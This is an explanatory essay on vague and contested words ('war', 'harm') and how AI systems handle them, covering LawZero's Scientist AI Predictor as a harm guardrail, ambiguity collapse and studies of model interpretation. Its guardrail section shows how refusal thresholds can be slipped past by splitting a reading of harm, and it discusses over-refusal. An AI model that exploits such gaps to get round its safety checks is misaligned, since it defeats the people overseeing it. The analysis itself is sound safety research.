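| 20 or 60 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 10 or 70 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0 or 80 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

"Between 10 and 70" is the best precise range, since a narrower one would exclude numbers the speaker thinks possible. But it doesn't show that 40 is the speaker's best guess. "Around 40" does, because 40 falls within every margin that "around" could mean, including narrow ones that exclude 10.

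Égré and Spector measure the gap between the two people's credences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ P(k) × log(P(k) / Q(k)), adding over all numbers k

Here P is the speaker's credence and Q is the listener's. The result is 0.89 for "between 10 and 70" and 0.65 for "around 40". Each number is also the extra penalty the speaker would expect the listener to receive under the logarithmic scoring rule, another proper rule. The vague phrase therefore leaves the listener with the better forecast.

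The result is consistent with Lipman's, because this speaker can always choose the same phrase for the same state of knowledge, which makes the language precise by Lipman's definition. It also leaves out messages that state probabilities outright. A speaker who could list all nine credences would do better than one who said "around 40", but would need a much longer sentence. Égré and Spector don't claim to explain why someone who knows that 103 people came would still say "about a hundred".

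They prove that "tall" always shifts a listener's credence towards greater heights, much as "war" shifted it towards higher death tolls in Lassiter and Goodman's model, and they expect the result to extend to other vague words. A reporter with only a rough idea of how many people died could use "war" to convey it. That purpose is a less convincing explanation for "hostile or warlike action" in an insurance policy, whose drafters weren't trying to convey a guess about a quantity. A simpler explanation is that agreeing on every possible case would have been slow and expensive, so they left the rare ones to the courts.

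## AI systems that give probabilities for statements in ordinary language

A human forecaster asked about "war" can ask what the word means or decline to answer, but an AI system that gives a probability for any sentence must often handle words whose meaning is unsettled. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has proposed such a system, called Scientist AI.

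### How Scientist AI would assign probabilities

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a system whose central component is a neural network called the Predictor. In the paper's example, someone enters "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the Predictor returns 0.05. This number is meant to be the probability that the statement is true, whereas an ordinary language model computes probabilities for which words come next.

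The theory is in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). Each valid statement has a variable that equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. P₀ is a prior over all these variables, intended to favour explanations with short descriptions, and Dₙ is the training data. The ideal answer to the question "how likely is y, given x?" is the Bayesian one:

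Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Nobody could compute this exactly, so developers would train the Predictor with a penalty that reaches zero only when its answers match Pₙ.

Before training, software would label measurements, program outputs and proofs as facts, and nearly everything else as "communication acts", meaning that a certain source said a certain thing at a certain time. A record that the Flat Earth Society made a claim in 2025 can be true even if the claim is false. The Predictor then has to explain why people said what they said, with possible explanations such as the claim being true or a group sharing false beliefs.

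This handles part of the problem with "war". Vance's supporters and critics can agree that he said "I wouldn't call it a war", so the system can learn from his remark without first deciding whether he was right. The approach is still a design. Bengio and colleagues list what the sorting software must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it.

### Statements with no settled meaning

In this theory, a valid statement must be true or false. "Red is the best color" doesn't qualify, but "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" does. Bengio and colleagues treat contested claims similarly. People who disagree about whether ethical statements can be true still agree that "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'" is either true or false. The paper limits its accuracy guarantees to "such determinate claims only".

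A list of who said that A and B are at war doesn't answer the question of whether they are. The training method also requires the system, when a record states that someone claimed x, to include the truth of x among the possible explanations. Given "the minister said that A and B were at war", the Predictor therefore has to form a probability for "A and B were at war".

Bengio and colleagues don't explain how to tell whether that sentence is valid, like the one about rain, or invalid, like the one about red. They can't exclude every vague sentence, because even "it will rain in Montreal" has borderline cases, such as a few drops of drizzle at noon.

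If the sentence "A and B were at war" is included, the mathematics matches epistemicism, because every possible assignment of truth values makes the sentence either true or false, even when the assignment also contains a full record of nine days of strikes. The ideal distribution is also joint over statements, so it can ensure that, of two similar clashes, either both count as wars or neither does.

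To handle ambiguity, the paper requires "semantic coverage", meaning the Predictor must not confidently exclude the intended reading of a statement unless the data rule it out by deduction. Any remaining ambiguity should appear as uncertainty in the answer. Bengio and colleagues assume that enough data and computing power will produce semantic coverage, arguing that a misreading would fit badly with the statement's paraphrases, translations, contradictions and related measurements. They suggest checking whether paraphrases and translations of a statement get the same probability.

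That is plausible for "bat", where the speaker intended one of two meanings. It helps less with the nine days of strikes, because the speaker may have had no exact threshold in mind. Translating "war" into French gives "guerre", which is vague in much the same cases. In the kind of dispute Gallie described, each side intends a different reading and thinks the other side's is wrong. The Predictor could still return 0.5, but the theory doesn't identify what would have that probability.

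### Several readings of "harm"

LawZero first plans to use the Predictor as a guardrail that blocks dangerous outputs, which depends on the word "harm", a concept at least as contested as "war". In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working. It then estimates a 30% chance that sharing this estimate with the user would cause harm, so the system withholds the answer.

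In a 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Bengio said that some approaches to safe AI need a formula that equals 1 when harm occurs and 0 otherwise. He thinks writing such a formula is essentially impossible for anything that involves people and society. His own approach describes harm in ordinary language. He argued that if a statement about harm has several interpretations, the predicted probability moves away from 0 and 1, "which means probably the request will be rejected".

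A system that averages over several readings of "harm" can still allow an action that is harmful on one of them. When the facts are certain, the averaged probability of harm is the total weight of the readings on which the action is harmful. Suppose the system refuses anything above 0.05, and an action is certain to be harmful on one reading with a weight of 0.04 and harmless on all the others. Including that reading raises the probability from 0 to 0.04, which is still below the threshold, so the system allows the action.

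Designers could lower the threshold for the worst outcomes. If the harm would be a loss of 100 and the action would gain only 1, a 0.04 chance of harm means an expected loss of 4, which is a good reason to refuse. But the weight of 0.04 reflects how likely people are to mean this by "harm", not how much it matters to those who do. A small group's idea of serious harm could get a weight that low just because the group is small.

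An earlier blog post, Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, seems to offer more protection. It proposes that an AI should entertain all plausible interpretations of harm and reject an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts major harm. The formal version, however, is to look for a hypothesis H such that:

P(H, harm | a, c, D) > threshold

Here a is the action, c is the context and D is the data. The left side is the probability that H is correct *and* harm occurs, so it cannot exceed 0.04 for a hypothesis with a weight of 0.04. With the same threshold, this test is never stricter than averaging, because the average is the sum of these products over all hypotheses.

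Bengio's verbal rule would need two cut-offs, one for how much weight makes a reading plausible and one for how likely harm must be on that reading. Suppose the possible meanings of "harm" have these weights: physical injury 0.60, financial loss 0.25, emotional distress 0.11 and damage to reputation 0.04. The averaging rule and the formal test require refusal above 0.05. The verbal rule counts any reading with a weight of at least 0.01 as plausible, and requires refusal if harm is more likely than not on any plausible reading.

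| Action | Average over readings | Largest single product | Highest chance on any plausible reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to damage a reputation, with no other harm | 0.04, allow | 0.04, allow | 1, refuse |
| 5% chance of injury, 8% of financial loss, 10% of distress | 0.061, refuse | 0.03, allow | 0.10, allow |
| Certain to cause distress, with no other harm | 0.11, refuse | 0.11, refuse | 1, refuse |

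The verbal rule catches the action that the other two miss. It would also stop a newspaper's AI system from publishing an accurate report of a fraud, since the report would certainly damage someone's reputation. With a long enough list of readings, almost every action is harmful under at least one of them, and a system that avoided all such actions would be useless. The formal test has a different weakness. If someone divides "emotional distress" into three kinds, each with a weight of about 0.037, the system allows the third action too.

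The idea of acting cautiously when an instruction has several readings predates Scientist AI. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed "inverse reward design", in which a robot treats the goal its designers wrote down as evidence of what they wanted. In their example, the designers scored grass and dirt but did not consider lava. Their instructions fit many possible goals, including some that make lava terrible, so a cautious robot goes around it. This works because the detour is acceptable on every reading. A newspaper with evidence of a fraud has no option that is acceptable on every reading, because staying silent harms the fraud's next victims.

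The 2026 paper uses another test, which compares releasing an answer with withholding it:

Increase = logit P(harm if released) − logit P(harm if withheld), where logit p = log(p / (1 − p))

The system withholds an answer if releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by at least a set factor. Suppose that factor is ten. If the probability of harm is 0.001 when the system withholds the answer and 0.04 when it releases it, releasing it raises the odds about 42-fold. The system therefore withholds the answer, which the 0.05 threshold let through.

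But a broad reading of "harm" can mask a danger under a stricter one. Suppose each reading has a weight of 0.4. Ordinary events will satisfy the broad reading anyway, while only the release would satisfy the strict one. Releasing the answer then raises the probability of harm from 0.4 to 0.8, so the odds rise only sixfold, from 0.67 to 4, and the system releases it. Bengio and colleagues expect a hazardous reading to push the system towards withholding. The strict reading does so here, but too weakly, because the broad reading has already made the odds high. Comparing the odds separately under each reading would show the much larger increase under the strict one.

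### What one number leaves out

When a guardrail estimates a 0.30 probability of harm, the uncertainty could be about the facts or about what "harm" means. The toxin might have a 30% chance of killing someone, or the answer might be certain to cause an event that counts as harm only under interpretations whose weights total 0.30. A user who sees only a refusal has even less information than one who sees the number.

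In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio also said that neural networks will always make mistakes. To address this, he described a second output, a confidence interval around each probability that estimates how close the network's answer is to the ideal probability. A perfect Predictor would always calculate the ideal probability correctly, but could still give 0.5 for the fully documented clash with 60 deaths.

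To show both kinds of doubt, the system would have to report a probability and a weight for each reading, as a careful human forecaster does. For the four definitions of war used earlier, it would report eight numbers.

The Predictor's design may make it fairly easy to handle several definitions of "war", because every query can include context. A program could query the probability that A and B will be at war given that "war" means fighting with at least 1,000 deaths, then repeat the query for each of the other definitions. A separate query could cover how a court is likely to rule. Listing the definitions is harder. The design includes an "Explainer", which generates statements that might help to explain a query. It could also generate statements about what a word means, although Bengio and colleagues don't describe this use.

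### Ambiguity collapse

Most people who ask an AI system about a contested word today use an ordinary chatbot, which often picks one interpretation and answers without giving a probability. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "ambiguity collapse" when a language model picks one of several legitimate interpretations of a term, bypassing the ways people normally argue about and justify a meaning. Their definition covers vague words as well as ambiguous ones, but excludes words with only one sensible meaning in context, such as "bat" in a sentence about cricket.

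Courts and committees routinely settle what words mean, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons why it is worse for a model to do so. A single cheap system can apply the same reading to an enormous number of cases, people tend to treat its polished answer as final, and there is usually no identifiable author to challenge and no procedure for appeal.

In 2023, a school district in Iowa used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue for books depicting "sex acts", because state law prohibited such books. The Bible is a borderline case, but a "yes" or "no" from the model doesn't show that, or which passages make the case difficult.

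The paper groups the risks by what they affect. People may stop thinking a question through, and the power to decide what words mean may pass from accountable institutions to AI developers. The answer may omit reasonable alternatives or present a value judgement as a neutral description. Across society, an early interpretation may become fixed as the default. Models may also give different groups different interpretations of a word such as "equality", so that people think they agree when they don't.

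One of the case studies is *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under a contractor's insurance. Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. Critics have mostly questioned whether a model can report that meaning reliably. Gur-Arieh and colleagues would object even if it could, because "landscaping" has several reasonable meanings, and a judge is supposed to choose among them for reasons that other people can contest. That is a fair criticism of a judge who just adopts the model's answer, but it applies less to Newsom, because he discussed his use of the model in a published opinion and other people have criticised that use.

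Another case study concerns Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own answers using written principles. When He and colleagues asked a panel of models to apply Anthropic's principles to the same scenarios, the models disagreed about "humanity's benefit" in 85% of them. These researchers want to refine the rules until the models agree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the disagreement reflects reasonable moral differences, and would be more worried if every model had agreed, because that would give a false impression of consensus. But a model that has to answer must act on some interpretation, and a more precise rule at least lets outsiders see which one its developers chose.

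One proposed remedy is to change training. Developers could reward models for listing several readings or asking a question, and stop penalising every answer that hedges. Chatbots could also show rival interpretations side by side. For content moderation, Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a system that checks each post against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system treats the post as borderline and sends it to the people who write the policy.

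A single probability averaged over the different readings of a statement would avoid relying on just one reading, but someone who saw "0.3" still wouldn't learn what the readings were.

### Whether models reproduce the spread of human readings

A model whose answers matched the range of human judgements could supply weights for definitions without a new survey for every word. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) describes two measures of this match. If p is the probability that a human annotator gives a text a certain label, the variance of the human answers is p × (1 − p). The first measure is whether the model's predicted variance rises and falls with the human variance, and the second is how close its predicted probability is to p.

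A model needs to predict both which label the majority would choose and how much people disagree. If 20% of people would call a clash a war and the model predicts 80%, it gets the variance exactly right, at 0.16, but the majority wrong. Testing only the majority's label would be even worse than testing only the variance, because a model could get a perfect score without ever indicating that anyone disagreed.

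The texts that are difficult for people also seem to be difficult for models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human coders in 14 studies, and counted a text as ambiguous if two people had labelled it differently. In the studies with more reliable human coding, the models' average agreement with a human coder was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because when two people disagree, a model cannot agree with both. Still, the drop suggests that much of the models' apparent error comes from unclear texts or instructions.

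Words for probability make a good test case because people's numerical interpretations of them are well studied. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested 19 models on 11 such expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and their answers varied most for "possible", which people interpret in two different ways. But they gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher probabilities than people do. Asking the models to explain their answers made each model more consistent but increased the differences between models. Someone who repeatedly questions one model could therefore mistake its consistency for general agreement about what a word means.

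Results for other vague words are less clear. *VAQUUM* (2025) tested models that process both images and text on statements using words such as "few" and "many". The models' judgements partly matched people's, but how closely depended on the testing method. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) had one model, Claude Haiku, turn ten words for intensity into numbers, and found that it compressed the differences between them. The study did not compare the model with people, so the compression could be a fault in the model or a feature of English.

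Training may help models reflect human disagreement. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for matching the distribution of human answers and gives more weight to examples on which people disagree. It reports that the resulting models handle highly ambiguous material better. Like any survey of usage, even a perfect match would not settle how people ought to use a word.

### Clarifying questions and changes of wording

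Asking what the user means is often better than guessing, but models rarely do it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, yet answer similar questions without seeking clarification. Anthropic's Claude models asked most often, but for at most about 5% of ambiguous questions that came without extra context. The models almost never refused to answer. Some ambiguities make no difference to what the user should do, so asking isn't always necessary, but it is hard to believe that this is true of 95% of them.

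A model that chooses a reading should at least choose the same one when someone rephrases the question. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 138 scenarios based on real insurance contracts. In one, the question is whether a policy that covers "car accessories" covers a damaged satellite navigation system. The researchers put each scenario in nine forms to 14 models with publicly available weights and to OpenAI's GPT-4, and measured the probability that each model's answer would begin with "yes" or "no". Some forms swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", some asked whether the customer was *not* covered, and others reversed the order of two written options.

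Small changes in the question could produce completely different rulings. Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models with 1,338 American native speakers of English, who could answer "yes", "no" or "can't decide". The models' answers correlated at best moderately with the human answers, and for some models only when the question took certain forms. The researchers point out that a party to a lawsuit could choose the wording that favours its side.

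This is a problem for anyone who wants to use such numbers as credences. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 both when asked whether the customer is covered and when asked whether the customer is not covered, the two probabilities add up to 1.6 instead of 1, and averaging over definitions can't explain that. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models may well be more consistent. In the study of probability words, only the most advanced models stayed coherent when converting words into numbers and back. That is encouraging, but the insurance test is harder because the model has to apply a word to a disputed case.
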